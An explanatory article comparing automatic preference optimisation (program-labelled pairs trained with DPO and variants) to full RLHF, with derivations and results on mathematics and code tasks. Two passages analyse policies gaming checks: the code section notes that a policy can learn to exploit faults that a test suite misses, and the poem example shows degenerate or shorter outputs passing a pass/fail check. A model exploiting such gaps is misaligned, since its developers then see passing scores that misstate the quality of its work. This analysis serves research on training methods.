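# Automatic preference optimisation and full RLHF: what is missing without human preference data or a trained reward model

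## What does full RLHF consist of, and which parts does an automatic pipeline lack?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. The language model then writes many more answers and is trained to favour the ones that score well. OpenAI used the method for its InstructGPT models in early 2022 and, with slightly different data collection, for ChatGPT later that year.

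Automatic preference optimisation is a simpler relative of RLHF in which a program, rather than people, sorts a model's answers into better and worse. The program might compare the last line of a worked solution with the known result, or run code against a set of tests, and the model then trains on the sorted pairs. The name is a descriptive label for a family of methods with no established name. The terms used in papers include structured or synthetic preference data, and iterative DPO with verifiable rewards (DPO, direct preference optimisation, is a way of training on such pairs without a separate reward model). These methods use no human comparisons, no trained reward model, and no human reactions to new answers as the model changes. The effect of omitting each part depends on its role in full RLHF.

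### From a text predictor to a policy

During pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text, and whether the continuation answers a question is partly luck. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on several openly released models, gives an example in his web textbook, the RLHF Book. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's large base model Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a dated item about an executive order, and the place of 2009 in the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, answered in two sentences and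 stopped.

Researchers call all such further training post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns the form of an answer.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A language model can be treated as a policy that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each answer y to a prompt x. Usually the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends after that answer, so the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Before further training, developers usually set aside a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and then penalise the policy for moving away from it.

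### The three stages of InstructGPT

Later work treats the pipeline from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as standard. Researchers at OpenAI used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely a candidate's rankings matched the researchers' own.

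Stage one was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors wrote the model answers, and most of the prompts too.

Stage two produced the reward model. It used about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers of OpenAI's API. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and a human preference dataset is a collection of such human comparisons or rankings. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single pool, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

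Contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. These rates are about what one should expect, since researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other 73% of the time. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so for most labels the dataset doesn't show whether a second contractor would have disagreed.

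In stage three, the policy generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 further prompts, roughly eight per prompt. The prompts all came from customers and had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This training did not require anyone to read the answers, which is a major reason for using a reward model.

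Ouyang and colleagues add that stages two and three can alternate, with comparisons of answers from the current best policy used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Some of their comparisons came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, but most were of answers from the supervised models, so even in the textbook case, people's feedback mostly lagged behind the policy.

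In the headline result, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The test prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, which probably favoured InstructGPT. However, the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and labellers who had supplied no training data ranked the models in much the same way.

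### Turning comparisons into a score, and the score into a policy

A ranking says only that one answer beat another, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it this way:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

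Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", r(x, y) is the unknown score of answer y to prompt x, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a two-point gap gives it 88%.

Developers train the reward model by searching for parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose the average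 score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

The survey's running example shows how little information each label contains. When asked whether it knew who the South African president was, one model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. A person chose the second answer. The reward model receives both texts and the choice, but not whether the name or the caveat decided it, which it has to learn from thousands of other pairs.

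With a score in hand, the aim of stage three fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

D is the set of training prompts and 𝔼 stands for an average, so the left-hand term is the average score of the answers that the policy π itself writes. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference model gives low probability. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

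Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that price, an answer whose log ratio is 50 loses one point of reward. Spread over an answer of 100 tokens, that means a policy which has made each token about 1.65 times as probable as before. So the penalty leaves quite a lot of room. It exists because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy that trains against it for long enough finds answers that the reward model overrates. The name for this is overoptimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. (The final InstructGPT models had one more term in the objective, which mixed in ordinary pretraining text to repair losses on public benchmarks. It made little difference to what labellers preferred.)

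The objective does not require r to come from people. A program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one can supply it without any change to the algorithm.

### Three choices that people run together

Discussions of these methods often treat "RLHF or not" as a single question. It is at least three.

The answers can be judged by a person, an AI judge (a language model with instructions to score or compare answers), or a programmatic evaluator (fixed code such as an answer matcher or a test suite). In some unusual cases, the label follows from which model wrote the answer. According to the RLHF Book, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models, took their chosen answers from a language model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected answers from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

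Pipelines also differ in whether they train a reward model, which is independent of who or what judges the answers. DPO, for example, can learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. Conversely, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a language model on tasks with verifiable answers, rather than on human preferences, until it could serve as the reward model for a second language model. This reward model reasons about several answers at once and compares them.

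Pipelines also differ in whether they use on-policy data, meaning answers written by the current policy or a recent version of it. Online feedback means judgements of new answers made during training. Plain DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs, often from other models. Online DPO, a later variant, samples new answers from the current policy and has them judged during training. In InstructGPT, the reward model scored new answers from the policy, but people had mostly compared older ones.

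The table classifies the main methods by these choices. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name RLVR for Tülu 3 in autumn 2024.

| Method | Who judges | Reward model trained? | Fresh answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLHF, as in InstructGPT | People | Yes, on their comparisons | Yes for the reward model's scores, only in part for people's comparisons |
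| DPO on human pairs | People | No separate one | Usually not |
| RLAIF | An AI judge | Often, on the AI judge's comparisons; otherwise its scores serve as the reward directly | Yes |
| RLVR | A program | No | Yes |
| Automatic preference optimisation | A program | No | Either one fixed set of pairs, or new pairs each round |

These terms name stages of training, and a finished model has often gone through several. Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, mostly labelled by AI, and then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used programs to check answers to reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

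### What the name "RLHF" covers

Definitions of RLHF differ mainly in whether they include DPO. Aggarwal and colleagues use a narrow definition, in which RLHF relies on scalar reward models trained on human preference data, while RLVR relies on rule-based verifiers. Taken strictly, this definition excludes DPO, even when it is trained on human preference pairs. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly in their survey of RLHF, which covers both the two-stage route through a reward model and the one-stage route of DPO, with AI feedback and verifiable rewards as extensions. Lambert observes in the RLHF Book that in casual use the term has come to stand for several overlapping approaches.

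Both conventions are reasonable. DPO starts from the same kind of human comparisons as InstructGPT and aims at the same penalised objective, so a name that refers to human feedback fits it well enough. But plain DPO produces no separate reward model and does not train on newly generated answers, and a reader who sees "RLHF" may assume that it does both. Below, *full RLHF* refers only to training a reward model on human comparisons and then using reinforcement learning on new answers that this model scores. DPO on human pairs therefore counts as training on human preferences, but not as full RLHF.

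What an automatic pipeline lacks depends less on whether it uses DPO or PPO than on where its labels come from. The labels define what "better" means, and the optimiser only determines how efficiently the policy improves by that definition. If a program still supplies the labels, replacing DPO with PPO may help the policy pass the program's checks more often, but it adds no information about what people prefer.

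Lambert concludes from the literature on DPO and its variants that the choice among them matters far less than the initial model and the data. That conclusion covers only one family of methods, and he also reports that reinforcement learning on fresh answers tends to reach higher peak performance than plain DPO, so the optimiser still matters.

Ouyang and colleagues compared different training data while keeping the training method roughly constant. They used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of standard language-processing tasks, FLAN and T0. They compared the resulting models with their own supervised model, trained on about 13,000 prompts with contractors' demonstrations. Despite the much larger datasets, labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers only about 30% of the time and the T0 model's about 27%. The researchers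 attribute this to the collections' focus on tasks that automatic metrics can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of their customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label source, because the prompts changed along with the answers and the test prompts resembled the contractors' data.

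An automatic pipeline usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and it can keep the reference model and the penalty. It can also generate fresh answers at any time. Set against full RLHF, it lacks the following:

- A human preference dataset. Nobody has compared the answers, so the labels carry only what the evaluator's code checks.
- A reward model trained on human comparisons, and with it a score for answers to prompts that have no checkable result.
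- Human feedback on the policy's new answers. The program can judge each new batch, but by the same fixed rule as the last one.
- Human evaluation of the finished model, unless someone adds it. InstructGPT's headline figures are rates at which people preferred its answers, whereas a program reports how many answers passed its check.

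## How does a program's score become a training signal?

A program that checks answers returns a number, but training needs a rule for changing the policy's parameters. Automatic preference optimisation usually uses the numbers to build preference pairs, then trains the policy on those pairs with the DPO loss. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A programmatic evaluator for this prompt takes a few lines of code. It splits the answer into sentences and returns 1 if every sentence starts with g and 0 otherwise.

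### From eight poems to a preference pair

The policy first writes several answers to the prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. Suppose it writes eight poems, of which three pass the check and five fail. Its pass rate on this prompt is then roughly 3/8. Any passing poem can serve as the chosen answer and any failing poem as the rejected one, so there are 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs. The developer keeps one or more of these pairs, does the same for thousands of other prompts, and trains the policy on all the kept pairs with DPO. The process can stop there, or the newly trained policy can write eight new poems for another round.

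If all eight poems pass, or all eight fail, no pair exists and the developer drops the prompt. This happens most often to prompts with very low or very high pass rates. When the true pass rate is 0.375, all eight poems get the same score only about 2% of the time. When it is 0.01, all eight fail about 92% of the time, so the training set contains few of the prompts on which the policy does worst. Successful training also causes prompts to drop out because it raises their pass rates. At a pass rate of 0.82, all eight poems pass about 20% of the time.

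A dropped prompt can still be useful. Lambert points out that a model can learn from well-labelled comparisons even when every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, because the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. A person could rank eight poems that all fail a pass/fail check, which the check itself can't do. A graded check would recover some of that ranking. For example, code that returned the share of sentences starting with g would rank a poem with one slip above a poem that ignored the instruction.

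Lambert also describes a way to build the pair without running a check. The developer prompts a model twice, once with the constraint and once without, and marks the first answer as chosen. The prompt stored with the pair has to include the constraint, because otherwise the data would contain no reason to prefer that answer. When Lambert tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the poem written without the constraint was also weaker in general. The two poems therefore differ in both constraint-following and general quality, and the label doesn't show which difference matters.

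### Which passing poem, and which failing one?

When scores have many levels, a common rule is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, instead pairs the top answer with a random lower one. With a pass/fail score, the best-against-worst rule doesn't determine a single pair, because the three passing poems tie for best and the five failing poems tie for worst. The simplest way to break the ties is to draw one passing poem and one failing poem at random.

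Training a model on the best and worst of its scored answers can improve it a great deal, but sampling more answers to choose from can reduce the gain. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models built from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers sampled many answers per prompt, scored them with a ready-made reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and the worst. They then measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of 805 questions. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the win rate (adjusted for answer length) rose from 23.8% before this training to 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

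To find out why, the researchers sampled 200 answers per prompt and selected seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of four models, they trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, making 84 policies in total. In most cases, the best results came from a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer two below it.

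The choice of rejected answer mattered a lot. In a further run with 400 samples, the top-scoring answer remained the chosen one, and moving the rejected answer from the minimum score to two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%. The model learned little from pairs with similar scores, and the win rate was only 28.4% when the rejected answer scored two standard deviations above the mean. The researchers' practical recipe is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one.

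Their explanation is that the extremes of a large sample are outliers. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n samples is about 2σ√(2 log n), so it keeps widening as n grows. The pairs become too easy to tell apart, and the training loss gets very low without the policy improving. The loss curves fit this account, since best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they plotted. The formal argument is loose, however, because it inserts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. It therefore holds only if answers far apart in score are also easy for the policy to separate.

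The scores came from a trained reward model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a pass/fail check. If five out of eight poems fail, they all share the lowest score, so it can hardly be an outlier, and a failing poem drawn at random tends to be a typical failure. I expect the finding to matter more for graded program scores, such as the share of unit tests that a piece of code passes, where the worst of hundreds of answers might be an empty file.

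### The loss that turns pairs into updates

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from the penalised objective of full RLHF. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. This follows from dividing the objective by −β and rearranging, which leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the right-hand side of the formula, plus a term that doesn't depend on π. The divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical.

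Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So far the derivation has assumed nothing about how preferences arise. The assumption comes in at the next step, where Rafailov and colleagues take preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for each and cancels. Everything left is computable. Put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π*, look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

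$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each pair requires the log-probabilities of its two poems under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. According to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of Lambert's book, this halves peak memory.

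Consider one of the fifteen poem pairs, with β set to 0.5. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training raises the chosen poem's log-ratio to +2, that poem becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before. If it also lowers the rejected poem's log-ratio to −3, that poem becomes about one twentieth as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is then 5, which β scales to 2.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(2.5) = 0.079.

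The pair also has less influence by now, because the size of each update is proportional to σ(−β × gap), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.076. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can lower the probability of both answers, as long as it lowers the rejected one further. Lambert describes this as one of DPO's core problems, and adds that nobody knows its practical effect well. Log-ratios of −1 and −6, for example, give the same loss of 0.079, although the chosen poem has now lost almost two thirds of its probability. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair, which may or may not start their sentences with g.

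The loss depends on which of the two poems scored higher, not on the size of the gap, so a rejected poem with one slip gets the same label as one that ignored the instruction.

### Where a pass/fail reward would stop

What would the penalised objective do with the program's scores if it used them directly? Set r to 1 for a passing poem and 0 for a failing one. In the formula for the best policy, every passing poem gets a factor of exp(1/β) and every failing poem a factor of exp(0), which is 1. If p is the reference model's pass rate and p* the best policy's, then

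$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which is about 7.39 when β is 0.5. A pass rate of 0.375 means odds of 0.6, which become 4.43, or a pass rate of about 0.82. The policy still writes some failing poems because, at this β, removing them would increase the penalty more than the reward. With β at 1 the pass rate would reach only 0.62, and with β at 0.1 it would exceed 0.999. A pass rate of exactly zero stays at zero for any β, since there are no passing poems to make more likely.

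*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the corresponding formula for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rescales each reward by the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. In this formula, the exponent 1/β is divided by the standard deviation of the pass/fail score, which is 0.48 at a pass rate of 0.375. For the poem, one round of exact optimisation at the same β would give a pass rate of about 0.97 instead of 0.82. A given β therefore doesn't set the same strength of penalty in different algorithms.

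These figures describe perfect optimisation over all conceivable policies, and real training falls well short of that. Mroueh trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β at 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. As predicted, among the questions he tracked, the success rate barely changed on those the model never answered correctly at the start.

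### A label that never varies

DPO replaces the scores 1 and 0 with the labels "chosen" and "rejected", which imply a much larger difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer beats another with probability P, the gap between their rewards is log(P/(1 − P)). The gap is 1.1 when three in four readers prefer one poem to another, and 4.6 when 99 in 100 do. But a program that compares the same passing and failing poems returns the same result every time, so P is 1 and the gap is infinite.

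*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the gap in the formula for the best policy is infinite, the failing answer's probability is zero for every value of β. Raising β to keep the policy near the reference model therefore does not change the policy that training eventually reaches.

The DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap between the log-ratios. For the poem pair, the loss is 0.079 when the gap is 5, 0.0067 when it is 10, and 0.00005 when it is 20. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, though by less and less. With the pass/fail reward, the best policy has a gap of exactly 1/β = 2 between passing and failing poems, which the policy with log-ratios of +2 and −3 already exceeds. The program, the poems and β are the same in both calculations. The results differ because the developer reduced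 the two scores to an ordering, which discarded the size of the difference between them, and the Bradley–Terry model replaced it with an infinite difference.

The infinite gap also undermines the usual argument that DPO and full RLHF have the same optimal policy. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but their proof assumes that some finite set of rewards fits the comparisons best, and none does when the labels never vary.

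Human data has a similar problem. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, a dataset with only one or two labels for that pair may well record a preference of 100%, and most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT had a single label. I think the problem is milder there, because human labels conflict in ways that labels from code applying one rule to every pair do not. One labeller prefers the longer of two answers and another, on a similar prompt, prefers the shorter. A single network has to fit both choices, which keeps the gaps smaller.

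Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF may suffer less in practice because its reward models underfit. The ideal rewards for comparisons that are always won would be infinite, but actual reward models return finite scores, which the penalty can still offset. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it trains no reward model.

Their experiments are tiny. One has no prompt and only three possible answers, and its data consists of three comparisons in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every penalty strength they tried. That confirms the mathematics, but a language model has far more possible answers and usually far fewer training steps, so we can't assume it will reach the same end point. The researchers left tests on language models to later work.

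### How to give training a stopping point

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, (gap − 1/(2β))². This loss is smallest at a finite gap of 1/(2β), which is 1 for the poem pair. The loss is 1 at the starting gap of 0 and 16 at a gap of 5, so training pulls back a policy that has passed the target.

Later papers raise two objections to IPO. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises its uniform target for strengthening the signal from pairs of nearly equal quality and weakening it for pairs with a clear winner. This seems minor when the labels come from a pass/fail check, which doesn't distinguish close pairs from clear ones anyway. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more serious objection. IPO controls the gap between the two answers'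 log-ratios to the reference model, but not how far either answer moves from that model. If the target gap is 1, log-ratios of 0 and −1 satisfy it, and so do −5 and −6. Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the data leaves out some possible answers, and with language models it always leaves out nearly all of them.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the scores, training the policy so that β times the gap equals the difference in reward between the two answers. (The paper uses a different symbol for the penalty.) For a passing and a failing poem the difference is 1, so the target gap is 2, and a perfect fit reproduces the pass rate of 0.82. Two passing poems have a difference of 0 and a target gap of 0, so such a pair can stay in the data, where it trains the policy to keep their relative probabilities unchanged. REBEL accepts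 any reward function, including a fixed metric, although its experiments mostly use learned reward models. Each round penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model, so the odds of passing grow by the same factor every time. A second round would raise the poem's pass rate from 0.82 to 0.97.

A developer can also keep plain DPO and stop training early, which Azar and colleagues mention as a standard practice. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, made a single pass over their data with very small step sizes. Early stopping keeps the gap finite, but its size depends heavily on the step size and the number of steps, and the developer can no longer predict from β how far the policy will move.

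Labels that sometimes flip would help too. If the program's result were wrong at random 5% of the time, the DPO loss would have a minimum at a gap of log(19)/β, or 5.9. A developer can get the same effect without corrupting any data by writing the loss as if each label were only 95% certain. Programs' real mistakes are less useful because they tend to repeat. For example, if a poem opens with "Gracious Mr. Finn glides by.", a crude checker splits the line after "Mr.", finds a sentence that starts with F, and fails the poem every time. DPO treats that wrong label as being as certain as a right one. Occasional timeouts in a test suite are closer to random noise.

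The table compares the stopping points for β = 0.5. The last column shows what a pass rate of 0.375 would become if the target gap separated every passing poem from every failing one.

| Training rule | Target gap between log-ratios | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, label never varies | No limit | 1 |
| DPO, label treated as 95% certain | 5.9 | 0.995 |
| DPO, three readers in four agree with the label | 2.2 | 0.84 |
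| REBEL, scores of 1 and 0 | 2 | 0.82 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.62 |

### Two poems that both pass

All of these remedies concern how far training should follow the program's labels. None of them changes what the labels contain. Suppose that two of the three passing poems are these:

> Gold turns slowly in the green glass. Gravel shifts beneath her. Gone is the river she never knew.

> Goldfish go. Goldfish go. Goldfish go.

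The program returns 1 for both, so no preference pair contains the two together. Most readers would pick the first without hesitation, and a person's choice between them would go into a human preference dataset as an ordinary comparison. In the automatic pipeline, the second poem is the chosen answer in five of the fifteen possible pairs, the same number as the first. If one of the five rejected poems is lovely but has a single sentence that starts with "The", the policy learns to prefer "Goldfish go" to that as well. (A reader who takes the instruction strictly might agree with the program there.)

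With a pass/fail reward, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing poem by the same factor, about 2.2 in this example. So if the reference model was twice as likely to write the second poem as the first, the trained policy is too.

Training can even shift the policy towards worse poems. Suppose each sentence the policy writes has an independent 80% chance of starting with a g. A three-sentence poem then passes about half the time, and an eight-sentence poem only 17% of the time. Short poems are therefore more common among the chosen answers than among all the poems the policy wrote, so training makes the poems shorter, even though the program has no rule about length.

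## On which tasks does this work, and do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Researchers have used programs to sort answers on four main kinds of task. The program compares a final answer with a known one, runs code against tests, checks whether the text meets a writing constraint, or looks for evidence supporting factual claims. The results range from almost no gain to a 26-point gain in accuracy.

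### Final answers in mathematics

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reported the largest gain, also one of the earliest, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 worked solutions to every problem, and a program compared each final answer with the known one, ignoring the steps. The researchers then formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new model.

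Four rounds of training raised accuracy on test problems from 55.6% to 81.6%. Before training, a majority vote over 32 of the model's answers reached 70.7%, so training did more than make the model consistently give the answer it already gave most often.

The researchers repeated the experiment on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

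| Test | Before training | Plain DPO | Modified DPO, first round | Modified DPO, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 20.8 |

The modification adds a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. Without it, DPO on GSM8K made the chosen solutions less probable as training went on. The term may not always be necessary, since Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found no benefit from it when the policy kept generating new answers during training. In their runs, the probability of chosen answers didn't fall much in the first place.

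The GSM8K experiment did use some human writing. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's worked solution to the passing set, so a problem the model never solved could still yield a preference pair. ARC has no worked solutions, so they dropped the ARC questions that the model never solved.

Multiple-choice questions are also a weak check, since a random guess among four options passes a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it, though accuracy on ARC still rose. Lanchantin and colleagues were more cautious and removed multiple-choice questions from their training data. They also removed proof problems, which an answer matcher can't check.

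Even matching final answers gets difficult once they are more than numbers. Standard tools treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, but equations, matrices and piecewise functions can take many equivalent forms. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based matcher, and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether two such expressions were equivalent. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them, though this figure isn't either checker's overall accuracy because it covers only disputed cases. For training on such problems, the researchers got the best results with a large language model as the verifier. This verifier is itself a trained model, but it compares each answer with a known one and doesn't have to predict what people would prefer.

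### Unit tests for code

Gains on code have been much smaller in recent work, at least for models that were already good at coding. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with three code models that had undergone extensive post-training. Each model wrote eight solutions to each training problem. The researchers ran the solutions against the problem's test suite and kept at most one that passed and one that failed.

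The paper compares training with DPO, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) and its own method. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. The paper's own method adds a separate label for each function inside a program. The table shows the percentage of problems that one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, solved on four benchmarks.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
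|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 74.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 85.4 | 74.1 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 87.8 | 74.1 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| KTO with function labels | 87.8 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

The 26.7% improvement that the paper reports as its best result on BigCodeBench Hard is relative, as the model went from solving 15 of the 148 problems to solving 19. The advantage of function labels over plain KTO remained on the two harder benchmarks when the researchers repeated training with three random seeds, so it is probably real, but it is small.

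The function labels also expose faults that an ordinary test suite misses. A larger model split a reference solution into functions and wrote tests for each one. The researchers then put each candidate function into the reference program and ran that function's tests. For each of the three models, they found about 1,200 to 1,400 conflicts, where a program passed the whole test suite although one of its functions failed its own tests. When they left these conflicts out of the function-level training signal, the advantage over KTO on BigCodeBench Hard disappeared. This suggests that the useful information came largely from faults the original tests had missed, and a policy can learn to exploit such gaps.

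The extra tests weren't perfect either, but they usually identified the faulty functions. Replacing the functions that failed them with reference versions repaired 74.9% of the failing programs, while replacing the same number of functions that had passed repaired 1.2%. GPT-5.4 mini was a poor substitute for the tests as a judge. It agreed with them on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so it labelled almost half of the passing functions as broken. Training on its labels gave worse results.

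Plain DPO on test results can even make a model worse. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *IterPref* that it lowered CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat's average score over nine measures from 49.3 to 47.0 and left DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct's unchanged at 45.5. Their explanation is that a failing program is often almost right, but the label "rejected" counts against every line, even if only one is wrong.

To avoid this, they had GPT-4o write tasks, code and tests, and revise the code until it passed. They used the final version as the chosen answer and an earlier version as the rejected one, and training penalised only the lines that had changed. This raised the two averages to 52.5 and 48.8. Nechnech and colleagues later tested the method, by then renamed Target-DPO, on their own three models and found less improvement. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct went from 10.1% to 10.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, and their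 DeepSeek model stayed at 10.8%.

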